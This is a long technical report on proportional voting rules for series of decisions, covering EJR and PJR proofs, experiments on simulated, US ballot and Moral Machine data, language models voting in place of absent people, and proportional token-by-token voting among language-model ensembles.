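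The proof of EJR looks at how changing individual decisions would affect the score. Take again 30 out of 100 voters who agree in 20 rounds and are entitled to six decisions, and suppose that none of them approves more than five. In each of these 20 rounds separately, replace the decision with the alternative the group agrees on. Then add up the 20 resulting changes in the score.

Each member disapproves of at least 15 of the 20 decisions, and one more satisfied round is worth at least 1/6 to someone who has five or fewer. Across the 20 changes, the 30 members therefore gain at least 30 × 15 × 1/6 = 75. An outsider who approves of U decisions loses 1/U each time a change removes one of them. At most U changes can do this, so each outsider loses at most 1 in total, and the 70 outsiders lose at most 70. The 20 changes together raise the score by at least 5, so at least one of them raises it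 by 0.25 or more, which means the sequence did not have the highest score.

Finding the sequence with the highest score is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. But the proof works for any sequence whose score no single change can raise by much. Local-search PAV starts with any sequence and changes one decision at a time, as long as each change adds at least n/T² to the score. With five voters and five rounds, the threshold is 0.2. If the search starts from five As, which score 6.85, changing one A to B raises the score to 8.25, and changing another raises it to 8.5. No further change raises the score, so the search stops.

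Chandak and colleagues prove that this version also satisfies EJR. The limit on the number of changes doesn't depend on the number of voters. For 100 rounds, the limit is about 52,000, and each change requires a search through all the rounds and alternatives.

Phillips and colleagues show that local-search PAV with a suitable threshold also satisfies EJR+, so it protects many groups that agree only in part. It can still violate FJR. In Teh's example, all three voters do better with b, b, b than with a, a, a, but the search can stop at a, a, a. Changing one decision to b would give two voters a second satisfied round, worth 1/2 each, and take away the third voter's only one, worth 1, so the score would stay at 3.

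Teh solves this by subtracting a tiny multiple of the lowest satisfaction from the score. This slightly rewards leaving somebody with less, which here breaks the tie in favour of changing the first decision to b. The second change then raises the PAV score from 3 to 3.83, and the third raises it to 4.5, giving everyone a satisfaction of 2. Teh proves that the modified search always satisfies the stronger FJR+. The bound on its running time is polynomial but grows with slightly more than the fifth power of the number of rounds, so the search could be slow for a long series.

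### What a rule cannot do without foresight

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which both Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares miss a better outcome because they make each decision without information about later ones. Seven voters make seven decisions. Five of them always want b. The other two both want a in the first two rounds, and after that neither agrees with anybody. Both rules give b five decisions and each of the other two voters one, for a favourite that nobody else shares. Choosing a in the first two rounds and b in the last five would still give the majority five decisions, but the other two voters would get two each. PAV never misses a change like this, which benefits some voters and harms none, because any such change raises its score. Local search can miss such an improvement if it requires changing several decisions at once.

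Better online rules could not remove the problem completely. A semi-online rule decides each round in turn but is given the total number of rounds in advance. Elkind and colleagues prove that even with this information, every such rule violates EJR for some series of votes. It follows that every online rule does too.

Impossibility results of this kind often rely on an opponent who sees the decisions so far and picks later votes to cause as much trouble as possible. Chandak and colleagues use one to prove that a semi-online rule can miss a stronger version of PJR even when the votes allow it. In their earlier construction, with 1,000 voters and 30 rounds, any 45 voters share an alternative in each of the first 20 rounds, and the stronger version entitles any such group to one decision. After 29 rounds, at least 91 voters have got nothing. The opponent picks 46 of them and has each want something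 different in the last round, while all other voters agree on c. Whatever wins, at least 45 voters who agreed in 20 rounds end with nothing. If the last round's votes had been known from the start, choosing an alternative that 45 of these 46 shared in round 1 and c in round 30 would have left at most one person with nothing.

The impossibility result relies on an opponent who chooses votes to produce the worst case, and real votes are not usually chosen to defeat the rule. The result therefore shows that no online rule can guarantee that it will always treat groups fairly, but it does not show that unfair treatment will be common.

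No one knows whether an online rule can satisfy Weak EJR. Chandak and colleagues described the question as open in the journal version of their work in February 2026, and Borodin and Lueger still treated it as unresolved that March. The question is hard because a positive answer would also settle the well-known problem of whether a committee method can satisfy EJR for every committee size while only ever adding members, so that nobody elected to a committee of five loses their seat when it grows to six.

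An online rule can elect a committee by repeatedly choosing one candidate from those not yet elected. The members join one at a time, so a larger committee always contains the smaller one. Suppose a group that deserves ℓ seats approves at least ℓ candidates in common, but none of its members has approved ℓ of the winners. Then at least one of the common candidates has not been elected, so the group has agreed on a candidate in every round so far. Weak EJR then requires at least one member to have approved ℓ of the winners, which is a contradiction.

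An online method that satisfies EJR already exists for the simpler case where the alternatives and the votes are the same in every round. But Sequential Phragmén fails EJR even in that case, as the ten-voter example shows.

### Matching a rule to an AI system

Sequential Phragmén is the natural choice when nobody knows how many decisions there will be, as with food donations and many texts that language models write together, where the models also determine when the text ends. The rule requires storing only one number per voter, and its guarantee holds no matter when the series ends. It adds negligible computation compared with running the models.

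Equal Shares needs a number of rounds that can be relied on in advance, as in a report of exactly 40 paragraphs. Its advantage is a stronger guarantee for individual members of a group that always agrees. That guarantee matters less if alliances keep changing, and Sequential Phragmén is safer if groups tend to agree early and split later. The choice of rule also matters less when every round is a yes-or-no question on which every voter takes a side. Chandak and colleagues cite work by Freeman and colleagues showing that, in this case, all three rules meet even the generous version of PJR, which is based on a group's share of all the rounds.

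PAV suits plans made all at once, such as a week of group activities. It may also suit Peters's proposal for combining raters' judgments across many prompts, because a developer can collect all the judgments before deciding the outcome for any prompt. Raters usually see only some of the prompts, so the developer would probably need a model of each rater to fill in the missing judgments.

Computing PAV exactly is practical only for a moderate number of voters. When Chandak and colleagues computed it for US elections, they left out those with more than 10,000 voters because the calculation took too long. Local search is the better option for large electorates.

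An ensemble of five language models has only 31 possible groups, so a method can check every one, which would be impractical in a large electorate. Elkind and colleagues describe an offline method, the Greedy Cohesive Rule, that does this. It picks the group with the largest entitlement, drops every group that overlaps with it and repeats. It then gives the chosen groups their decisions, starting with those that agree in the fewest rounds, because they have the fewest opportunities. The result satisfies EJR. Elkind and colleagues also express EJR as equations and inequalities for a standard solver. Unlike local search, this lets the user add requirements, for example that every model must approve at least three decisions, and find the outcome with the highest total satisfaction that meets them all.

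All three rules can handle voters with unequal weights, such as the stakeholder groups at 412 Food Rescue. A voter with a weight of 3 should count like three voters who always vote alike. Equal Shares therefore gives this voter a budget three times as large, PAV multiplies the voter's part of the score by 3, and Sequential Phragmén gives the voter three columns in the water tank. If the groups at 412 Food Rescue always wanted different recipients, Sequential Phragmén with the average weights that participants suggested would let staff decide 46 out of 100 donations, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

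Proportionality is harder to guarantee when voters rank the alternatives. The simplest approach is to treat each voter's top few alternatives as approved, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and a group may agree when each member approves three alternatives but not when each approves one. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* examines whether one series of decisions can be fair for every possible cutoff. No version of EJR can always be satisfied for every cutoff, even offline. PJR can be if the cutoff is the same for all voters and rounds, but only offline. For groups that agree in every round, a semi-online rule can guarantee PJR even if the cutoff changes between rounds.

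An online rule can also protect people who always rank the same set of alternatives above all others, even if they disagree about the order within that set. It builds on Solid Coalition Refinement, a committee rule from *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024). The online rule could suit systems like the one in Pittsburgh, where every model ranks all the possible recipients. If a fifth of the models always put the same four shelters at the top, those models would count as a group without anyone choosing a cutoff.

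If every voter may have a different cutoff in every round, no rule can guarantee any version of JR or PJR. The best any rule can do is come close to PJR, and letting voters take turns choosing their own favourite achieves this. It works because a voter's first choice counts as approved whatever the cutoff. Borodin and Lueger similarly show that, with approval votes, taking turns satisfies PJR up to a fixed shortfall, which matters less as the series gets longer.

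Taking turns, however, ignores agreement between voters. If ten voters each have a favourite that no one else approves, but all approve one other alternative, taking turns may satisfy each voter only once in ten rounds, while the shared alternative would satisfy everyone every time. The other rules take such overlaps into account, so they are usually better if a reasonable cutoff is available.

Language models produce probabilities instead of approvals when they choose the next token. A cutoff can turn these into approvals too, but then a model that gives a token a probability of 99% has no more influence than one that gives it 30%, as long as both probabilities are above the cutoff.

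## Experiments with proportional rules on simulated, real and predicted votes

A guarantee such as PJR protects groups even in the worst case, but it doesn't show how much difference a rule makes on ordinary votes. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested the rules on simulated votes, real American ballots, and votes predicted by models trained on the Moral Machine data.

The experiments compared seven rules. Three were PAV, Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares. When Equal Shares stopped early, Sequential Phragmén took over. Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, two online rules proposed by Lackner, are designed to be proportional but meet none of the guarantees. Perpetual Quota sets a target for each voter and gives more weight to voters further below their targets. In every round, each voter's target rises by the share of voters who support the most popular alternative that the voter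 approves. Perpetual Consensus charges a winner's supporters equal amounts and ignores voters in debt. The two baselines were approval voting, which picks the alternative with the most approvals in each round, and taking turns.

### Measuring how evenly a rule treats voters

Chandak and colleagues express satisfaction as a share of the rounds and report three measures. The first is the average over all voters. The second is the 25th percentile, the level of satisfaction that the least satisfied quarter of voters do not exceed. (They did not use the minimum because it was often zero.) The third is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality:

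G = (sum of |U_i − U_j| over all ordered pairs of voters i and j) / (2n · sum of all U_i).

It is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied and close to 1 when one voter out of many gets everything.

Shah and colleagues also apply the Gini coefficient to influence. Each decision carries one unit of influence, split equally among the voters who approve it. The earlier example, in which 70 people always want golf, 30 always want a film, and they meet ten times, shows that the difference matters.

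| Golf and films | Average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini, satisfaction | Gini, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

The proportional outcome gives everyone equal influence but leaves the smaller group less satisfied. Splitting the evenings in half makes satisfaction equal by giving the smaller group more than its share. Chandak and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient for satisfaction, so a lower value indicates greater equality but not necessarily greater proportionality. The 25th percentile is also limited, because a rule could shut out a tenth of the voters completely without affecting it.

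### Simulated voters

In the simulations, voters and alternatives are points on a square map. The voters keep the same positions for 50 rounds, while each round has a new random set of alternatives. Each voter approves the closest alternative and any other at most 1.5 times as far away. With 20 voters and 20 alternatives per round, each voter approves about two alternatives.

Chandak and colleagues placed the voters in clusters to study groups. The table gives the mean results over 1,000 trials for one such population, in which two-thirds of the voters are located around one point and one-third around another.

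| Rule | Average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| PAV | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Equal Shares | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Taking turns | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Approval voting left the bottom quarter of voters with almost nothing. PAV raised the 25th percentile by the equivalent of 12 decisions out of 50, while the average voter lost only two or three. Taking turns also helped the bottom quarter, but it had the lowest average because it doesn't take into account alternatives that many voters could agree on.

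How much a proportional rule lowered the average depended on how the voters were spread out. With one cluster of 40% of the voters and three of 20%, PAV lowered the average only from 0.30 to 0.27 and raised the 25th percentile from 0.03 to 0.18. With clusters of 80% and 20%, the average fell further, from 0.71 to 0.63. The choice of rule mattered least when two clusters were close together and voters approved many alternatives. In one such test with 50 voters, approval voting and PAV both had an average of 0.67, and their 25th percentiles were 0.36 and 0.39.

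Lackner's two rules did about as well for the bottom quarter as the rules with guarantees, and in some populations they produced the most equal results. A guarantee therefore adds little to the typical outcome on votes like these, and is useful mainly as protection when votes are less typical.

### American ballots

A ballot paper in a US general election covers many contests, from federal offices to local yes-or-no measures. Some counties publish anonymised records of how each person voted on every contest. Chandak and colleagues collected such records from 15 counties for 2020 and 2022 and treated each contest as a round. They had 41 sets of ballots from Shasta County in California, with an average of 32 contests and 1,682 voters each, and 169 sets from 14 counties in Colorado. Each set usually covered one voting district.

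| Rule | Shasta: average | Shasta: 25th percentile | Shasta: Gini | Colorado: average | Colorado: 25th percentile | Colorado: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PAV | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Equal Shares | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
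| Perpetual Quota | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Taking turns | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Approval voting is equivalent to the method these elections use. On a ballot with 32 contests, switching to PAV in Shasta County would raise the 25th percentile of voter satisfaction from 8 decisions to about 11 and lower the average by less than one decision. This is the best evidence in the experiments that a proportional rule can help a dissatisfied minority with little loss to the average voter, because the votes come from real people and nobody selected the contests for disagreement.

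The calculation is not a practical plan for elections. It treats every district as if it decided all its contests alone, although a single district cannot choose a governor. It also gives the choice of governor and a minor local measure equal weight, and a proportional rule might give an office to the less popular candidate because that candidate's supporters had lost elsewhere on the ballot. Chandak and colleagues also had to treat contests for several seats on a board as contests for one seat. They say that how the rules behave on political votes needs much more analysis.

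### Countries as voters

The third experiment tested virtual democracy. The voters were the country models mentioned earlier, one for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers in the Moral Machine data. For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on 100 answers from each country.

Each trial had 100 rounds. In the main version, each round offered 100 alternatives, each country's model approved only its favourite, and a voting rule chose the winner. The combined model instead picked the alternative it scored highest.

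With randomly chosen alternatives, every method except taking turns gave nearly the same results. Average satisfaction was 0.91 for both PAV and the combined model, and 0.92 for approval voting. Like Baharav and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues found that the models mostly agreed. They then searched a pool of 240,000 alternatives for the 500 that the country models ranked most differently, and drew each round's alternatives from those. This table shows the results.

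| Method | Average satisfaction | 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Approval voting | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| PAV | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Equal Shares | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Taking turns | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

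The combined model behaved much like approval voting. Chandak and colleagues reported in the February 2026 journal version that the two made the same choice in 87% of rounds; the figure was 84% in the March 2025 version. The combined model agreed less often with the five rules that aim at proportionality, from 61% of rounds for Perpetual Consensus to 76% for PAV.

The evidence that those five rules treated countries more fairly is weaker. Their Gini coefficients were only slightly smaller, at 0.15 against 0.16 or 0.17, although Chandak and colleagues describe them as much smaller. PAV raised the 25th percentile by three points and lowered the average by seven, compared with a gain of nine and a loss of two in Shasta County. Results were similar when the researchers changed the number of alternatives and the number that each country approved.

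One likely reason is that even these alternatives did not divide the countries much. Under approval voting, the average country still approved 83% of the decisions. When most countries agree and the rest want different things, deciding a round in favor of a dissenter pleases few countries and disappoints many.

The set-up also limits what the results can show about people. Each country had one vote, whatever its population, so a large group of small countries could win many rounds while representing relatively few people. Weighting countries by population would correct this, but a single model per country would still not reflect disagreements among its citizens. The satisfaction scores come from the models' predicted votes, and nobody asked the respondents what they thought of the decisions. Chandak and colleagues chose the data for convenience and do not consider the ethics of self-driving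 cars a promising use for their rules.

### Why equal training data was not enough

Training a model on the same number of answers from each country gives every country the same weight, but it does not ensure that the model merges their views proportionally. Approval voting also gives every voter the same weight, and a majority can still win every round.

Suppose 120 of the 197 countries always prefer one kind of alternative and the other 77 always prefer the opposite kind. The training data contain 12,000 answers from the first camp and 7,700 from the second, so training scores the first camp's alternatives higher, by about ln(12,000/7,700) = 0.44. The combined model always picks the alternative with the highest score, however narrow the gap, so the 77 countries lose all 100 rounds, as the minority does in Peters's emoji example. If the 197 country models voted separately, Sequential Phragmén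 would give the 77 about 39 rounds.

According to *PAFO* (2026), a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences because the majority usually supplies most of the data. To suit different groups of users, *PAFO* trains further copies of the model on each minority's data, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Sampling each country equally removes the advantage of countries with many respondents, but a large camp of like-minded countries still supplies most of the data.

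Another risk of pooled training is that one model fitted to judgments from many cultures could learn a rule that none of those cultures holds. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns the allocation of humanitarian aid, warns of this. It was probably not the main problem in the Moral Machine test, where the combined model usually picked the alternative with the most support. Some improvements to the training method would not make it more proportional. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who change the weights in the training objective so that the model reliably follows pairwise majorities. This would prevent some odd results but would not help a minority that loses every pairwise vote.

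### Models that vote for absent people

Only models voted in the Moral Machine test, whereas Shah and colleagues used models only to replace absent people. They compared approval voting, Sequential Phragmén and Lackner's two rules. They measured voters' influence, whether voters received their expected share of decisions, and how long their "dry spells" lasted (runs of rounds in which a voter approves none of the decisions). When people were absent, influence became less equal and dry spells grew longer. When models voted in their place, the results were typically not significantly different from those with full turnout.

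In a larger study, *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used language models to create more than 50,000 artificial voters from descriptions of real people. The journal version (2026) reports 363 elections, up from 306 in an earlier draft. All the data come from surveys about three US presidential elections and from one participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau. The researchers produced the 363 elections by rerunning these votes with different language models, ballot formats, voter descriptions and counting methods. For instance, 207 of the elections use a single survey in which 3,314 people in Aarau chose among five hypothetical projects.

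The real 2023 vote in Aarau offered 33 projects. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of them, and the town used Equal Shares to choose the winners. Majumdar and colleagues compared Equal Shares and a version of Phragmén's method with the usual "greedy" count, which funds the most popular projects in turn until the money runs out. They measured how many of the pairwise preferences in the human ballots or results also appeared in the artificial ones.

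In an earlier version of the study, which used three language models, the artificial ballots for the real Aarau vote matched only 5% of the human voters' pairwise preferences on average, compared with 27% in the five-project survey and 82% in the two-candidate US elections. But the artificial ballots often chose the same winning projects as the human ones. Under Equal Shares and Phragmén's method, the two results agreed by 68.8% on average, which Majumdar and colleagues report as 30.7% higher than under the greedy count. Part of this advantage arose because Equal Shares funds more projects, and it fell to 21.4% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

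The ballot format also affected the language models more than it affected people. When the same people voted in different formats, such as naming one project or approving several, their choices were 97% consistent, compared with 72% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for Llama 3 8B. Llama scored higher than GPT-3.5 partly because it kept choosing from a small set of projects. Equal Shares again reduced the effect on the outcome, and its winners were 12.2% more consistent across formats than the greedy count's.

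To study abstention, Majumdar and colleagues removed voters who had traits linked to not voting, such as low political engagement, and put language models in their place. They then calculated how much of the damage the models repaired:

recovery = (agreement with models − agreement without them) / (1 − agreement without them),

where agreement means agreement with the result at full turnout. If abstention lowers agreement to 60% and the models raise it to 80%, the recovery is one half. In a group of 252 voters, 126 counted as having low engagement. Under Equal Shares, having models represent 94 of them recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than representing randomly chosen voters did. The difference was about 40% for people with low digital literacy and 25% for people with low trust.

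The voting rule mattered less here. On average, recovery was 7.5% higher under the two proportional methods than under the greedy count, or 6.7% higher when the number of winners was equal. The "abstainers" had in fact voted and filled in two surveys, so they may be easier to predict than people who don't vote.

With Equal Shares, 84% of the winning projects in Aarau stayed the same even when 80% of the voters were missing. Majumdar and colleagues attribute much of the rule's stability to cheap projects, which need little support and so tend to win regardless of who votes. This explanation does not apply to a series of rounds in which every decision has the same price and only one alternative can win.

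Proportional rules have another kind of stability that does carry over. Small errors in the size of a group cause small errors in its share of the decisions. Suppose 52% of voters always want one thing and 48% another, and the models' errors change these figures to 49% and 51%. Over 100 rounds, a majoritarian rule would go from giving the first group every decision to giving it none, while a proportional rule would go from giving it 52 decisions to giving it 49. When a majority is large and stable, though, such errors may not affect a majoritarian rule's decisions at all.

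In a text for the research institute Eteron (2026), Pournaras also reports that voters prefer methods such as Equal Shares and find them fairer even when they do not win.

### Results with a newer language model

The study's language models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are now old. A follow-up from the same group, *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to predict individual votes in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. It did not repeat the comparison of voting rules, so the Aarau results have yet to be confirmed with a current model.

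Claude predicted 82% to 85% of the votes correctly, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by at most 3.1 percentage points. Its errors for some groups were much larger but largely cancelled out in the total. It put the Democratic share 8.5 to 10.6 points too low among men and 3.3 to 8.6 points too high among women, which made the gap between them about three times its real size. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) similarly reports that language models closely reproduced the parties' vote shares in the 2021 Czech election, but accurate totals like these can hide large errors about particular groups.

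Repeating the question did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. Leaving gender out of the descriptions reduced the largest error for men or women by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy. Leaving out race had the opposite effect, as the predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from within a point of the real share to 18.5 points below it. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community also backfired. It raised the error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though this group had only 89 people.

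Exaggerated differences between groups could be a particular problem for proportional rules, which base a group's share on how often its members agree. If a model predicts that people with the same gender or education vote more alike than they really do, the rule may reserve decisions for those groups that many of their members do not want.

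## Letting several language models vote on each next word

Several language models can write a text together by voting on each new token, which means hundreds of rounds of voting per page. Existing ensembles combine the models' preferences at each token without holding a vote.

### Merging the probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running it picks one token, adds it to the text and has the model calculate new probabilities. The software usually samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The main alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token.

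*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes averaging the models' probabilities as one of the simplest ways to build an ensemble. If model i has weight λ_i and gives token y the probability p_i(y), and the weights add up to 1, the merged probability is

P(y) = λ_1 p_1(y) + λ_2 p_2(y) + ... + λ_n p_n(y).

Other ensembles pick a single model to write each token. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists several that train a classifier to decide which model should write next.

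Suppose a user wants travel advice with a few emojis. The user gives a weight of 0.7 to a model told to write plainly and 0.3 to one told to use emojis. The text so far is "Visit the cathedral".

| Next token | Plain model | Emoji model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 80% | 15% | 60.5% |
| "and" | 12% | 8% | 10.8% |
| Church emoji | 1% | 70% | 21.7% |
| All others | 7% | 7% | 7% |

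Greedy decoding picks the full stop. Whenever the plain model gives a token a probability above 5/7, or about 71%, that token wins whatever probabilities the emoji model assigns. If this happens at every point where an emoji could go, the user sees no emojis. Greedy decoding is therefore majoritarian in much the same way as choosing the most popular alternative in every round.

Sampling picks the emoji 22% of the time. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that sampling from the average gives each token the same probability as drawing one model at random by weight and sampling from that model alone. The probability of drawing model i and then getting token y from it is λ_i p_i(y), and summing this over all the models gives P(y). The emoji model therefore writes 30% of the tokens on average. This is random dictatorship,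 which Feffer and colleagues considered for virtual democracy, with a new draw for every token.

Developers can choose a setting between sampling and greedy decoding by lowering the "temperature", which exaggerates the differences between probabilities before the software samples. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Applying it to the average cuts the emoji's chance from 22% to about 11%, but applying it to each model before averaging raises the chance to about 28%, because the emoji model then gives the emoji a higher probability. Developers who want proportional influence should therefore adjust the temperature before averaging.

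Most ensemble research aims at accuracy, which can conflict with proportional representation. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues show that averaging the models' probabilities for whole answers cannot give higher expected accuracy than the best single model. They got better results with methods such as multiplying the probabilities, which favours text that every model assigns a reasonably high probability. In the travel example, a weighted product would give the emoji only about a 5% chance.

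### Peters's proposal

Sampling leaves each model's share to chance. If the two models disagree about 100 tokens, the emoji model will usually write between 21 and 39 of them. Like taking turns, sampling makes little use of compromises. If ten models with equal weights each give 60% probability to a different favourite and 35% to one token they share, sampling picks the shared token only 35% of the time.

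Peters proposes holding a vote instead:

1. Send the user's request and the text so far to every model, and collect the probabilities for the next token.
2. Treat each model as approving every token above a threshold, such as 20%.
3. Let a proportional rule such as Sequential Phragmén pick the winner, taking the models' weights into account.
4. Add the winning token to the text and query all the models again.

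With a threshold of 20%, the plain model approves only the full stop and the emoji model only the emoji. Sequential Phragmén picks the token that leaves its supporters with the lowest load. A token approved by only one model raises that model's load by 1/0.7, or 1.43, for the plain model and by 1/0.3, or 3.33, for the emoji model. If the models keep disagreeing, the vote goes as follows.

| Contested token | Level if the plain model wins | Level if the emoji model wins | Winner |
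|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 3.33 | Plain |
| 2 | 2.86 | 3.33 | Plain |
| 3 | 4.29 | 3.33 | Emoji |
| 4 | 4.29 | 6.67 | Plain |
| 5 | 5.71 | 6.67 | Plain |
| 6 | 7.14 | 6.67 | Emoji |

After ten contested tokens, the plain model has won seven and the emoji model three.

In slides from October 2024, Peters illustrates the idea with a slider that lets users set how many emojis they want. A more practical use is choosing between tools, such as web search, running code and image generation, since people differ in how often they want a chatbot to use each one. A developer could set up one model per tool, each with instructions to use that tool whenever it is appropriate, and let the user set the weights. This makes sense when several tools would work. If only a web search can answer a question, a low weight for searching makes the answer worse.

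Peters also considers using the method to write the committee's compromise document, where the weights could reflect how many people each member represents. This is harder than choosing tools, because a political view takes many tokens to express and the models' contributions have to fit together.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a prototype of proportional token voting. Chandak and colleagues mention merging language models only as a possible use of their rules. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) comes close. It also builds a text token by token from one model per person, but it does not use round-by-round approval votes. The evidence on how well Peters's proposal would work therefore comes from ensembles that researchers built for other purposes.

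### Tokens that every model approves

Even models with different instructions will often approve the same token, because grammar and spelling leave little choice. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that merges the models' probabilities only where this is both useful and safe. It merged them for about 5% of the tokens in mathematical answers and 15% in answers on general subjects. Models with opposing instructions would probably disagree more often than these did, but they may still agree on most tokens.

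This causes a serious problem for Sequential Phragmén. Suppose the plain model wins a contested token, so its load is 1.43 and the emoji model's is 0. Both models then approve the next token, perhaps "the". Its cost of 1 goes first to the model with the lower load, and the level at which both end up is

0.7 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 0 + 1 = 2.

Both loads are now 2, so they no longer reflect which model won the contested token. The plain model wins the next contested token too, with a level of 3.43 against 5.33. If at least one agreed token falls between every two contested ones, the emoji model never wins.

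This outcome does not violate PJR, because the emoji model approves at least half of all the tokens, more than its 30% share, even though any model would have written those tokens. Lackner and Maly proved that Sequential Phragmén lacks "independence of uncontroversial decisions", meaning that decisions that all voters agree on can affect its other choices. This would be especially damaging for tool choice, where hundreds of ordinary tokens may separate one decision from the next.

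A simple fix is to leave the loads unchanged whenever every model approves the winning token. The rule then runs only on the contested tokens, and its guarantees apply to those. Sampling doesn't need this fix, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones.

### Winning tokens without winning content

A model that wins 30% of the contested tokens may still not determine 30% of the content. It can add an emoji immediately, but it needs at least a sentence to make an argument, and Peters warns that heavier models can overrule a lighter one halfway through. Suppose the lighter model represents a committee member who wants to close some roads to cars. It wins a contested token, and the sentence begins "The council should close". The heavier model then wins the next contested token with "no", and the sentence becomes "The council should close no roads". Each model has won one contested token,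 but the sentence expresses only the heavier model's view.

This probably happens less often than one would expect from the number of tokens. After "close Mill Road to", almost any model will give "cars" a high probability. The danger is mainly at the few words where the meaning can still change.

Voting by token can also favour bland text. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that suited both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token favoured endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a plausible next word after both openings, while multiplying the probabilities of complete endings favoured "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author. Across 200 endings, the scores for complete endings correlated at 0.96 with the probabilities GPT-2 gave them after "My favorite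 physicist and author is", compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

Sequential Phragmén would have a similar tendency, although those methods multiply probabilities instead of counting approvals, and GPT-2 is far weaker than current models. When the two models' loads are equal, a token they both approve raises their loads by 1, while a token that only the model with more weight approves raises that model's load by 1.43. Common opening words would therefore tend to win, even if they lead to a sentence that serves neither side.

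Voting on whole sentences would stop one model from changing another's sentence halfway through. A model with a weight of 0.3 could expect to write 12 of 40 contested sentences. But Peters notes that two models will rarely propose exactly the same sentence, even when they mean the same thing. Their votes would then rarely agree, and the models would in effect take turns writing sentences.

Some newer ensembles avoid this by separating proposals from votes. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) describes methods in which several models each propose a span (a sequence of words or tokens) and the system picks the most promising one, often based on the probability the other models assign to it. A model can therefore support a sentence it would not have written. A proportional version could count each model as approving any proposal to which it assigns a high enough probability, and then apply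 Sequential Phragmén.

Probability is a poor measure of political agreement. A model may assign a very high probability to a cliché and a very low one to an unusual but welcome compromise. For committee documents, it would be better to have each model predict whether its member could accept the proposed sentence, so that the votes concern the content. That takes more computation, and the predictions may be wrong.

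### Earlier results change later votes

A language model calculates its probabilities from the text so far, which includes the results of all the earlier votes. This keeps the text coherent, but Peters points out that it could also make a losing model follow the majority. After hundreds of tokens without an emoji, the emoji model may give emojis a low probability because they no longer fit the style. It then approves the same tokens as the plain model, and the system records it as satisfied. No voting rule can correct this, just as none can correct wrongly predicted votes.

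Winning early should help a model with less weight, though the size of this effect is unknown. This is a reason to prefer Sequential Phragmén to the Method of Equal Shares. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and ten contested tokens, the lighter model wins its first token at the third position under Sequential Phragmén but only at the eighth under Equal Shares, when the style of the text may already be set.

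Developers could also repeat each model's instructions beside the latest part of the text. This would be easy to try because ensembles can already give every model a different prompt. Developers could test it by comparing how often the emoji model approves emojis after 500 tokens with and without the reminder. Voting on larger units would not remove the problem, since a model that has lost the vote on 20 paragraphs still reads the winning paragraphs before it votes on the next one.

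### Models with different tokenisers

Models from different companies often divide text into different tokens, so a token that one model approves may not exist in another's vocabulary. Any two of the three main models that Yun and colleagues tested split only 40% to 60% of 5,000 common English words in the same way.

Yun and colleagues give the example of the name "Sofia", which one model writes in pieces and another as a single token. If the ensemble picks "So", the single-token model has to continue from a partial word it would not normally produce. Its probabilities for the next token can then be badly wrong, and such errors build up in a long answer.

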